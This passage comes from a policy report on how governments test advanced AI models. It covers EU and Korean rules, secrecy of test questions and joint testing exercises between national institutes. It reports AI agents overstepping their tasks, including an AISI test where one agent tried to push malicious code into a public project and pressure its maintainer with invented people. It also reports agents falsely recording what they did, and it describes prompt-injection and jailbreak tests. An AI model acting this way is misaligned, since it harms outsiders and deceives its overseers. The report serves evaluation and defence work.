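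10^25 / (10,000 × 4 × 10^14) = 2.5 million seconds ≈ 29 days

The AI Office can demand documents from the developer. If those don't settle the matter, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. For the evaluation, it can request access to the model through the developer's programming interface or to the source code. Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers that released a model before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

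The Act does not list the tests, but the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives much of the detail. It names four risks that developers of the most powerful models should always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; offensive hacking; and harmful manipulation. This list is close to the dangerous capabilities that toolkits tend to omit. Signing the code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, and Meta declined. A company that does not sign must still meet the Act's duties and show in some other way that it does.

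These duties fall on the model's developer, not on a company such as an airline that rents the model for its chatbot. A company that trains a model further can become the developer of the new version, but the Commission's guidelines set the usual threshold at a third of the computing power used to train the original. The security company that trains an open-weight model on records of break-ins would almost certainly fall far below that threshold, however good at hacking its product became. The EU has therefore put the tests on the institutes' side of the divide and changed little for deployers.

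South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Its safety duties apply to systems trained with at least 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The same 10,000 chips would take about 290 days to do that much computing. Developers of those systems must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to monitor incidents and send the results to the science ministry. The Act doesn't require tests for hacking ability or knowledge about weapons. If the ministry suspects a violation, it can demand documents, send officials to investigate and order a correction. The maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), too little to deter a company that spends billions on computing. The government promised not to impose fines for at least a year.

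A law like the EU's would have only partly protected AISI in September. Britain could make early access a condition of selling a model there, and most developers would probably accept that rather than lose the market. But Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations, so a law that applies when a model goes on sale in Britain wouldn't have covered it. British law also couldn't lift an American restriction. Bloomberg reported that earlier in 2026 the US government had blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. A company facing both a British access requirement and an American ban would have to postpone its British launch or break one country's rules. The EU's AI Office would have the same difficulty.

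### What evaluators keep secret

An institute that has tested a model must then decide how much to publish. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a paper by Canada's innovation department (ISED) in a series by members of the Network, treats openness as the default. It recommends that evaluators publish the test's purpose and method, the exact model and settings, the uncertainty in the results and any conflict of interest, so that others can judge the result and, where possible, repeat it.

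ISED makes three exceptions. The first is for test materials that are dangerous in themselves. A serious test of weapons knowledge may need detailed questions with correct answers that would also serve as instructions for making a weapon. The second is for methods of attack. If testers publish a wording that gets past a model's safeguards, anyone can use it until the developer fixes the problem. The third is for questions that could leak into models' training data, a problem evaluators call contamination.

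These exceptions conflict with a public toolkit, which gives everybody the questions, the answers and the scoring rule, but they apply more strongly to some tests than to others. A simulated company network such as Zero Energy probably teaches a criminal little, because good hackers already know how networks fit together. The main risk of publishing it would be that models learn the solution. A set of expert answers about failed virus experiments could help a person directly, even if no model ever trained on it. WMDP's stand-in questions are safer to publish, but they measure the dangerous knowledge less directly.

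To limit contamination, ISED recommends keeping part of each question set private and comparing a model's scores on the public and private parts. Suppose 800 of a set's 1,000 questions are public, and a model gets 90% of the public ones and 70% of the private ones right. The 20-point gap has a 95% confidence interval of about 13 to 27 points, so it is too large to attribute to chance. The model has probably seen the public questions, unless they were easier.

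A small set gives a much weaker check. With 80 public and 20 private questions and the same two scores, the interval runs from about −1 to 41 points, so luck could only just explain the gap. The check can also fail in a way that adding private questions won't fix, because, as ISED points out, a developer can use the public questions to generate many similar ones and train on those. The model may then improve on both halves, shrinking the gap that would have exposed the problem. ISED therefore thinks evaluators need to withhold a large proportion of the set, though it acknowledges that they still disagree about how large.

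ISED argues from what the material contains and doesn't present a case in which somebody used a published test to do harm. That is reasonable for biology and attack methods, since a documented case would come only after the harm was done. The argument is weaker for hacking exercises, and Inspect's registry already includes dozens of real flaws and competition puzzles.

An evaluator can keep the questions secret and still publish other information about a test. ISED distinguishes three audiences: the public, trusted bodies such as other governments' institutes, and the developer, who may need every detail to repair the model. The evaluator can tell the public that a model answered 83 of 100 questions correctly, with a confidence interval of 74% to 89%. It can also say who wrote the questions and how they checked them, and give an invented example in the same format to show what the test is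 like.

By that standard, some governments have published less than they safely could. The business magazine Raconteur reported in an undated profile of AISI that the institute had evaluated 22 models, with their names withheld, but had published detailed evaluations of only two. In June 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) relayed a report that officials had told CAISI, the American testing body, to stop publishing what leading models can do. Any such order seems not to have covered Chinese models, because CAISI and AISI published their assessment of Kimi K3 in July. The American testing framework was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). ISED's reasons justify keeping test questions secret, but not withholding which capabilities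 the tests cover.

A toolkit could use a private test without containing it. The company would download ordinary software, connect its model, and receive a score from an institute's server. ISED considers impartial outside bodies well suited to withholding test questions and running tests with them. The company would have to trust the institute with access to its model. AI Verify's design avoids this by keeping everything on the company's own computers. The institute would also have to watch for users who repeatedly submit models to work out the questions from their scores.

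### Money, staff and time

Few people have the skills to run private tests. In AISI's account of its first year (2024), its chair recalled arriving in June 2023 to find one AI researcher in the department responsible. Less than a year later, the institute had more than 30 technical researchers. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with drawing talented people into government even though it pays less than the private sector, and call its technical staff its most critical asset.

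Britain gave the taskforce that became AISI an initial £100 million in 2023, while the US Congress set aside up to $10 million for the American institute in 2024. Comparing these sums exaggerates the difference, because the American institute sits inside NIST and can draw on its staff, and neither sum is an annual budget for 2026. But Bloomberg describes AISI as the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world. Ten other countries have set up similar organisations, most of which presumably have less to spend.

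ISED's paper refers readers to *What Should Evaluators Prioritise?*, a companion piece by the French institute, INESIA, which recommends starting from the decision a test will inform. Applying that rule leads to less obvious choices for an institute than for an airline. Suppose an institute has 30 specialist-weeks left in its year. It could spend all of them on a trial of whether a new model helps novices do better at laboratory work, or spend two on running the model through an existing hacking range. If the developer has already decided to apply its strictest biology safeguards, the trial's result won't affect the release. But if a high hacking score would lead the government to warn banks and hospitals, the two weeks on the range are the better use of the specialists' time.

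But that advice can undervalue slow research. An institute that did only the research needed for the next decision would probably never run the human trials that AISI uses to interpret its cheaper tests.

Testers also work to short deadlines, because developers want answers before launch. *Addressing Recent Incidents*, by Irregular, a private firm that tests models for hacking skill, puts the usual turnaround for such work at 48 to 72 hours. In three days, a team can run an existing test but has little time to investigate a strange result or check that the test environment works as intended.

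### When a test reached real people

On the morning of 28 July 2026, AISI's security staff noticed data leaving one of the institute's test systems through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (August 2026), the institute had been comparing two simulated networks by running seven models on them, for a total of 122 runs. In ten of those runs, an agent went beyond its task and acted on the live internet against real people and organisations.

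The staff counted 19 such actions, 17 by Claude Mythos 5 and 2 by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure the volunteer maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no resulting harm, but it acknowledged that in several cases an alert person, rather than a technical barrier, had prevented it.

GPT-5.6 Sol's two actions came from a single run. The other nine runs with such actions were Mythos 5's, or 21% of its 43 runs. That percentage is a poor guide to how often the model would do this elsewhere, partly because the nine runs weren't all independent. One agent had left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, along with accounts they could reuse, and later agents found and used them. The test was also unusual in several ways, and AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such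 behaviour is in other settings.

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. No agent had broken out of its sandbox. AISI had also switched off the developers' filters against hacking. Nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone, because earlier models had not seemed to need the instruction. In some runs, a mistake in the task description made the challenge look impossible to solve by the intended route. But agents also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions, so the mistake can't be the whole explanation.

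The first of these actions took place on 25 July, three days before anyone noticed. AISI's general security monitoring then raised an alert, and staff stopped every run within an hour. The institute had no system for watching this test while it ran. AISI also admitted that it had once judged open internet access an acceptable risk and had not revisited that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

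AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests. On 1 October, its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced that the institute could resume most of its testing after making three changes with help from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. It tightened control over what agents can reach on the internet, and staff must now justify that access for each test. It began monitoring tests live to try to block any agent that strays out of bounds. It also reconsidered how it designs tests, assuming that a capable model may exceed its instructions. AISI described these changes as a first phase.

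The pause lasted about two months and overlapped with the dispute over access. During the last week of September, AISI could not have run its riskiest hacking tests on a new model even if Anthropic or OpenAI had supplied one. Accounts that treat all 17 days of the dispute as lost testing time therefore overstate its effect on these tests, though AISI could have used those days for other tests. It published a simulated test of GPT-6 Astra on 28 September, according to its list of publications.

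Companies had similar trouble that summer. *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* (Kobie, 2026) covers Anthropic's return to testing under new rules. OpenAI has described how a misconfigured test at Irregular let its models reach the public internet.

### What ordinary firms could run

Irregular's case matters most for toolkits, because the firm runs such tests professionally and still failed to keep this one offline as it had intended. Its most sophisticated tests have many parts, and one wrong setting was enough to cause the failure. A retailer running a similar test from a downloaded package would have less experience and probably no security team to notice strange traffic.

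More testers also means more chances for a mistake. Suppose each firm that runs a realistic hacking test has a 1% chance of accidentally letting an agent reach outsiders. If one institute runs the test on everybody's behalf, the chance of an accident is 1%. If 500 firms each run it, the chance of at least one is over 99%:

1 − 0.99^500 ≈ 0.993

The 1% figure is invented, and most accidents would do no damage. But the arithmetic strengthens the argument for dividing the work, which until now was mainly that it saves effort.

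AISI can get a developer's filters switched off because it is a trusted partner, but a firm that rents a model normally has to test it with the filters on. The filters make an agent less likely to attack anyone during a test, but they also make its score a weaker measure of what the underlying model can do. A firm that uses an open-weight model may have no filters at all, in which case its test would be the most informative and also the most dangerous.

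The risk also varies greatly between tests. In a multiple-choice exam on hazardous knowledge, the model only answers questions, so it can't attack anyone. A hacking puzzle on a single practice machine needs no internet connection once the firm has installed the tools. Staged tests of deception can run entirely in simulation, as AISI's follow-up to the incident did, which makes them safer to distribute, though models may recognise them as tests. Only the most realistic tests, in which agents use the live internet for hours or days, clearly need the precautions that AISI took two months to put in place.

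Certified testing companies could form a middle group between institutes and ordinary firms. Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose that AISI help set the requirements and that Britain's national accreditation body certify the firms that meet them. The government already has an £11 million fund for new assurance technology. Certification would widen the supply of skilled testers, but Irregular's accident suggests that assessors would have to inspect a firm's network controls as well as its hackers' skill. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI will itself review outside testers' requests for internet access and the conditions under which a test must stop.

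A toolkit could build in some of these precautions, such as keeping internet access off by default, confirming that each challenge has a solution before the agent starts, and halting a run that tries to contact an unlisted address. But it couldn't supply a person to respond to an alarm. The agents in AISI's test first went beyond their task on Saturday 25 July, and nobody noticed until Tuesday.

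## Attempts to widen what governments test together

Governments have more practice sharing tests with each other than with companies. Since late 2024 the Network, the group of national institutes that Britain now coordinates, has run three joint exercises, and Singapore and South Korea have run a fourth on their own. Only one of the four measured a dangerous capability, but all of them give evidence on whether two teams that run the same test get the same result, which matters for any toolkit.

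### Three institutes and one arithmetic test

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama-3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, on grade-school arithmetic problems (GSM8K) and a reading test that includes unanswerable questions (SQuAD2.0). The American institute also ran a knowledge test in fourteen languages, on which the model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, the members knew that the arithmetic and reading tests were probably too easy, but used them anyway to study the process, including how well Moonshot and Inspect worked together.

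On the arithmetic test, Singapore got 89.9%, Britain 94.8% and the US 96.4%. The teams compared code and transcripts and found that they had set different limits on answer length and used different methods to extract the final number from the text. For example, a program that reads the number from the last line will mark a correct answer wrong if the model adds a closing remark or reaches the length limit. After the teams fixed these problems, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

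The reading scores differed because the teams had set up the test differently, so there was no error to fix. The British and Singaporean teams gave the model basic instructions and got scores of 73.3 and 77.5 on a 100-point scale. The American team wrote more detailed instructions, had the model reason before it answered, and got 82.7.

A company working on its own that ran the arithmetic test with Singapore's original settings would have had no reason to doubt its score of 89.9%. Singapore found the error because it could compare its results with those of two other institutes. A toolkit could offer a similar check by including reference scores for a few well-known models, so a user who got a very different score for one of them would know to look for a fault.

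### Refusals in ten languages

Singapore, Japan and Britain led the next exercise and gave a first account of it in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya and South Korea also took part. The US is not listed as a participant.

*Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how the institutes tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. They translated more than 6,000 prompts about privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards). The safeguards usually worked slightly less well in other languages than in English, but results in every language were within about 10 to 15% of the English results. The safeguards were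 weakest against jailbreaks and strongest for intellectual property.

In Cantonese, Malay, Mandarin, Telugu and Kiswahili, the models sometimes began with a warning and then gave part of the harmful instructions. These answers were hard to classify, and a grader that looks for warnings could count them as refusals. Literal translation also caused problems, because a prompt with English names or a reference to a Japanese media figure may not be a natural question in another language. Vij and colleagues recommend adapting prompts to each culture and having people continue to check the language model that graded the answers.

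These tests measured safeguards, so they show little about what the models could do without them. They also left out weapons. Four hundred of the prompts came from the MLCommons safety benchmark, which has a category for weapons of mass destruction, but the institutes chose four other categories. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from an industry body, cites the exercise but says more work remains on how cultural blind spots affect weapons and hacking risks.

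Singapore added the test sets to Moonshot. By August 2025, the AI Verify Foundation's list of Moonshot datasets included the intellectual property prompts in ten languages and the jailbreaking prompts in seven. A joint test can therefore reach a public toolkit within months, but somebody has to maintain it afterwards. Several of the privacy and violent-crime sets are described as hate-speech tests, and one set labelled Farsi has a file name that means French elsewhere in the list. A company that chose tests by their descriptions could easily report on the wrong risk.

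### Agents, private data and hacking

The Network's largest exercise, published in July 2025, had the same nine participants. The Australian Department of Industry's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) says the exercise was mainly meant to improve methods for testing agents, not to rank models. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) presents the results in two parts, one on fraud and leaks of private data and the other on hacking.

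For the part on leaks and fraud, the institutes gave two models simulated tools and 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were openly malicious, such as finding a fake passport. Others were innocent, but a file or web page the agent had to read contained an instruction to send the user's money or data to a stranger. The rest were innocent but easy to mishandle, such as a request to post tweets from a file when one tweet contained a password.

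The larger model passed between 33% and 57% of the tasks, depending on the language, and the smaller one between 14% and 35%. Some failures involved no harm, because an agent also failed an innocent task if it refused to do it or couldn't work the tools. About 30% of the innocent tasks in English ended this way. Pass rates also varied widely by type of task. On the English tasks about private data, the larger model passed 34% of the malicious requests, 72% of the innocent ones and 84% of those with a planted instruction. The French institute concluded that a single overall pass rate was extremely difficult to interpret.

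The Farsi results show how lack of skill can look like safety. Both models resisted planted instructions better in Farsi than in English. Canada's institute, which reviewed the Farsi runs, suspected that the models were worse at following any instructions in Farsi, because their tools failed more often and they left more harmful tasks half finished. It expects models to become less safe in Farsi as they get better at the language.

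Some of those tool failures came from the translation. The institutes had to translate the tasks and 132 tools into eight languages, and agree on which parts of the code to leave in English. If a translator changed a name in a task but not in the matching tool, the tool could fail and lower the agent's score for a reason unrelated to its behaviour. Some tools were also crude. A simulated search of GitHub, a site where programmers share code, didn't accept the real site's search commands, which agents kept using.

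Automated scoring worked less well than it had for chatbots. Two language models acted as judges, and the better one disagreed with human reviewers on 15% to 36% of the tasks, depending on the language, while the other disagreed on 23% to 41%. The judges tended to be too lenient. For example, they classed a request to move money from stolen accounts into a personal account as innocent.

The samples were also small. The larger model passed 57.1% of the tasks in English (about 89) and 47.4% in Farsi (about 74). If the two sets of results were independent, the 95% confidence interval for that gap would run from about −1 to 21 percentage points. The institutes also ran each language only once.

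Of everything tested in the four exercises, only the hacking part measured a dangerous capability. Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran it in Inspect on two openly released models. They used the competition puzzles in Cybench and 79 easier ones from Intercode, gave the models ten attempts at each, and varied one setting at a time. In one set of baseline runs, the models succeeded in 8% to 11% of attempts on Cybench and 57% to 68% on Intercode.

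Most of the settings made little difference. Doubling the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million produced almost no extra successes. Repeated attempts mattered more, because on about half of the Intercode puzzles, each model succeeded on some attempts and failed on others. A company that tried each puzzle only once could easily miss a skill the model has.

Faults in the tests were harder to deal with. In one puzzle, the agent was instructed to open a file called encrypt.txt, but the file was actually named encrypt.py, and four of ten attempts failed because of it. In another, the agent needed a file from the internet that the practice machine couldn't reach, and both models failed all ten attempts. A search for error messages found signs of such faults in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's.

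An automated review also found failed internet connections in nearly all of the 40 or so Intercode puzzles that the models usually failed, and in very few of the rest. Some of those puzzles may have seemed hard only because a file was missing, though a stuck agent is also more likely to try downloading things. In a hacking test, faults like these make a model look less dangerous than it is. Someone who installed the puzzles from a toolkit and saw a low score would probably be reassured.

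Singapore ran the leak and fraud tasks on Moonshot, but none of them were on Moonshot's public list a month after the results came out. For the hacking puzzles, the institutes used CAISI's version of Cybench, which CAISI had already made public on GitHub.

### Singapore and South Korea build the same test twice

The agents had struggled with private data even when nobody was attacking them, and Singapore and South Korea looked at this more closely. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) describes 12 everyday tasks, such as welcoming new staff, handling refunds and booking flights. The two countries' institutes agreed on the tasks and scoring criteria, then each built its own test environment, South Korea with Inspect and Singapore with in-house software. Each institute ran three models ten times on every task.

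The two environments gave different results. On the six tasks that Singapore had designed, the best model did everything correctly and safely in 35 of 60 runs in Singapore's environment and 21 of 60 in South Korea's. Luck is unlikely to explain that gap of 23 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 6 to 41). A toolkit with a pass mark of 50% would have passed the model in Singapore's environment and failed it in South Korea's. On the tasks that South Korea had designed, the most accurate model differed between the two environments.

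Models that did a task correctly could still handle data unsafely. In one task, a pushy customer asks about a delayed laptop and demands details of the supplier. In Singapore's environment, two of the models met every criterion for correct work in all ten runs but also broke at least one data-protection rule in each run.

An agent can also seem safe because it never gets far enough to do harm. If it doesn't send the email, it can't leak a password in it. Baek and colleagues therefore marked the safety criterion "not applicable" in such cases and reported how often this happened, which was up to 19% of the time for one model.

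The testers also found false reports in the logs. In one refund case, the agent noted that it must not reveal the customer's internal risk rating, revealed it, and then recorded that it had told the customer nothing about it. In another case, an agent said it could see a payment confirmation that had never appeared, and added the flights to the user's calendar. The testers could detect both by comparing what the agent said with what it did, without having to establish what it believed. Neither case proves that the agent intended to deceive.

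Scoring improved. The testers replaced vague criteria, such as whether an email disclosed "sensitive information", with factual ones, such as whether it disclosed an API key (a password for software). In the sample that people checked, the automated judge's scores matched theirs on 99.3% of individual criteria in Singapore's runs and 95.6% in South Korea's. For whole runs in Singapore, the match was 91.7%. In the 2025 exercise, the judges' scores had matched people's on between 59% and 85% of tasks. The models and tasks differed, so the clearer criteria may not account for all of the improvement.

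### What the Network's guidance covers

In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed its first guidance, *Best Practice*, for outside evaluators who test models on behalf of companies and governments. It covers only automated evaluations, in which software scores the answers, that use existing tests. The Network chose these because new evaluators will probably start with them.

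The guidance doesn't cover red-teaming, agent tests, expert assessment, propensity tests or human uplift studies, or give advice on building new tests and interpreting results. The Network says it may cover some of these areas later, and UK AISI reports that the next round of guidance will focus particularly on agents. For now, the Network offers little beyond references to other organisations' work for evaluators who want to know whether a model deceives people or how much it helps a novice.

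The guidance's scope doesn't match the division between everyday faults and dangerous capabilities. It mainly covers capability tests, including multiple-choice exams on hazardous knowledge. It excludes refusal tests, even automated ones, because the Network counts them as red-teaming. The guidance therefore gives evaluators good instructions for a hazardous-knowledge exam, which Moonshot lacks, but none for using Moonshot's weapons prompts.

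The Network warns that automation can create "selection pressure towards constructs that are readily machine-scoreable". For example, testers may want to know whether a model could guide a beginner through a laboratory procedure. Software can't assess the beginner's lab work, but it can mark a multiple-choice exam, so the testers use the exam and may gradually come to treat its score as a measure of how well the model can guide a beginner. The Network advises evaluators to decide explicitly whether to automate scoring, and to check a sample of automated scores against human judgement.

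Another piece of advice is hard to apply to dangerous capabilities. To avoid tuning a model to the test, evaluators should use 70% to 80% of the questions to find the best prompts and settings, and keep the rest for the final result. That works well for an exam with thousands of questions. With the 40 puzzles in the Network's version of Cybench, it would leave only 8 to 12 for the final test, and with ten puzzles a single success changes the score by ten percentage points. The Network calls the percentages a rule of thumb, but a different split wouldn't help much with so few puzzles.

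NIST had already released draft guidance, AI 800-2, on automated benchmark evaluations of language models. NIST said in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) that the Network's early agreement reflected much of CAISI's work, including this draft. The two documents overlap heavily. The Network took three design principles from NIST: results should be comparable, tests should resemble real use, and evaluators should control costs. It refers readers to the NIST draft for more detail on choosing tests, writing code and evaluating agents. The Network's main addition is advice for outside evaluators, especially on elicitation. Both documents concentrate on automated benchmarks. For uplift studies, the Network recommends guidance from RAND, a research organisation.

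The members have agreed on how to run a test more easily than on which dangers to test for. In UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, from early 2026, they agreed that evaluators should state their objectives, report uncertainty and make their work repeatable. They left open whether an evaluation should start from a "risk model", which is similar to a threat model. Without a risk model, they have no agreed basis for choosing which dangerous-capability tests to add to a shared toolkit.

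Their motives also differ. UK AISI presents the Network's work as a way to build trust and support AI adoption. NIST says that CAISI takes part to promote innovation, reflect American values and "counter authoritarian influence". Members with these different aims can still agree on how to score a benchmark, but they might find it harder to agree on a list of dangerous capabilities.

### Inspect spreads

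Much of this work now uses Inspect. In 2024 the institutes used it alongside Moonshot. By 2025 they ran the whole hacking part of the joint exercise on it, and in 2026 South Korea built its agent tests on it. CAISI has used Inspect's standard agent in its evaluations of Chinese models. The Network's guidance recommends Inspect and Moonshot as sources of ready-made public tests and as ways to avoid programming errors. At the Network's meeting in Seoul in July 2026, members showed each other evaluation tools, including AISI's newly released Engineering Playbook.

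Shared software makes it easier for institutes to exchange tests, because the one receiving a test doesn't have to rewrite it. Institutes running the same test in Inspect can still get different scores, because each can choose its own settings for the agent's environment, the simulated user and the limits on each run.

In Asia, the joint test by Singapore and South Korea, Singapore's October 2026 kit for agents and Japan's revised guide all deal with whether an agent does its job safely and stays under control. None of them measures the most an agent could do. They bring toolkits closer to covering autonomy and deception, but treat both as faults in a product rather than capabilities of a model.

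### Which tests governments could hand out

This record and the institutes' own testing give a fairly good idea of which tests could go into a public toolkit. "Vetted users" here means organisations that a government has checked, such as certified testing firms.

| Type of test | Who could run it | Finding that supports this |
|---|---|---|
| Public knowledge questions | Anyone | Three institutes got similar arithmetic scores after fixing their settings |
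| Agent tasks in a sandbox | Anyone for offline puzzles, vetted users for realistic networks | Three institutes ran public hacking puzzles in Inspect, but AISI's agents reached real people through the internet |
| Restricted weapons tests | An institute, or vetted users through its server | Canada's institute argues for withholding such material |
| Uplift trials | An institute | AISI's trials need many participants and can take several weeks |
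| Deception tests | Anyone for simple checks, an institute or vetted users for private scenarios | Singapore and South Korea caught false reports in logs, but some agents noticed the simulation |

Public knowledge questions are the easiest to add. Multiple-choice answers are simpler to mark than the arithmetic problems that caused Singapore's error, and anyone can already run WMDP, the multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, through Inspect. If Moonshot added WMDP, it would also need to count refusals separately and provide reference scores. Companies would still learn only roughly what a model knows, because the questions are public and models may have trained on them.

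Offline hacking puzzles are nearly as easy to distribute, and one government body, CAISI, has already released its version of Cybench. The toolkit's makers would have to confirm that every puzzle can be solved on the machine they supply, because a missing file can make a model look less skilled than it is. Users would also need to read some transcripts of failed attempts.

Tests on realistic networks need more care. Singapore and South Korea mostly used local copies of services such as email and databases, so an agent's mistakes couldn't affect strangers. But Slack, a workplace messaging service, was too difficult to copy, so the agents sent messages in a real workspace. Two government institutes could manage that risk by controlling who was in the workspace. A small company might connect the agent to the workspace its staff and customers use. This kind of test is better suited to vetted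 users, with someone watching each run.

The case for restricting weapons tests is stronger, since the material itself may be dangerous. An institute could still score models for vetted firms through its own server. None of the four joint exercises tried this, or shared a restricted weapons test even between governments, so no published evidence shows how well either would work. The institutes could start with a small trial in which two of them run the same private questions on one model and compare scores, as they did with arithmetic.

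A toolkit can't include an uplift trial, because most of the work is recruiting and supervising people, but it can include the trial's results. An institute could use them to publish the score on a public exam at which a model becomes concerning, which would help companies interpret their own scores. In the 2025 exercise, the French institute used "uplift" differently, for measures such as how often an agent fully carried out a malicious task. These measures involve no comparison with people working without the model.

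Deception tests are the most mixed in who can run them. Any company can compare its agent's claims with its logs, and Baek and colleagues' yes-or-no criteria are a practical model for a toolkit. A failed check is useful even if nobody can tell whether the agent meant to mislead. Staged tests need some private scenarios, which an institute or a vetted firm would have to run.

A lack of realism also limits what anyone can learn from a downloaded scenario. In the 2025 exercise, one agent invented an identity for an official application while saying that such simulations should be used responsibly. With the more realistic tools that Singapore and South Korea built, agents openly mentioned a simulation in only one of the 12 tasks, the flight booking. In one of those runs, the booking site wouldn't open, so the agent decided it was in a demonstration and began inventing a reservation to put in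 the user's calendar. A toolkit can supply the scenario and the scoring criteria, but each company would have to build a convincing copy of its own systems for the agent to work in.
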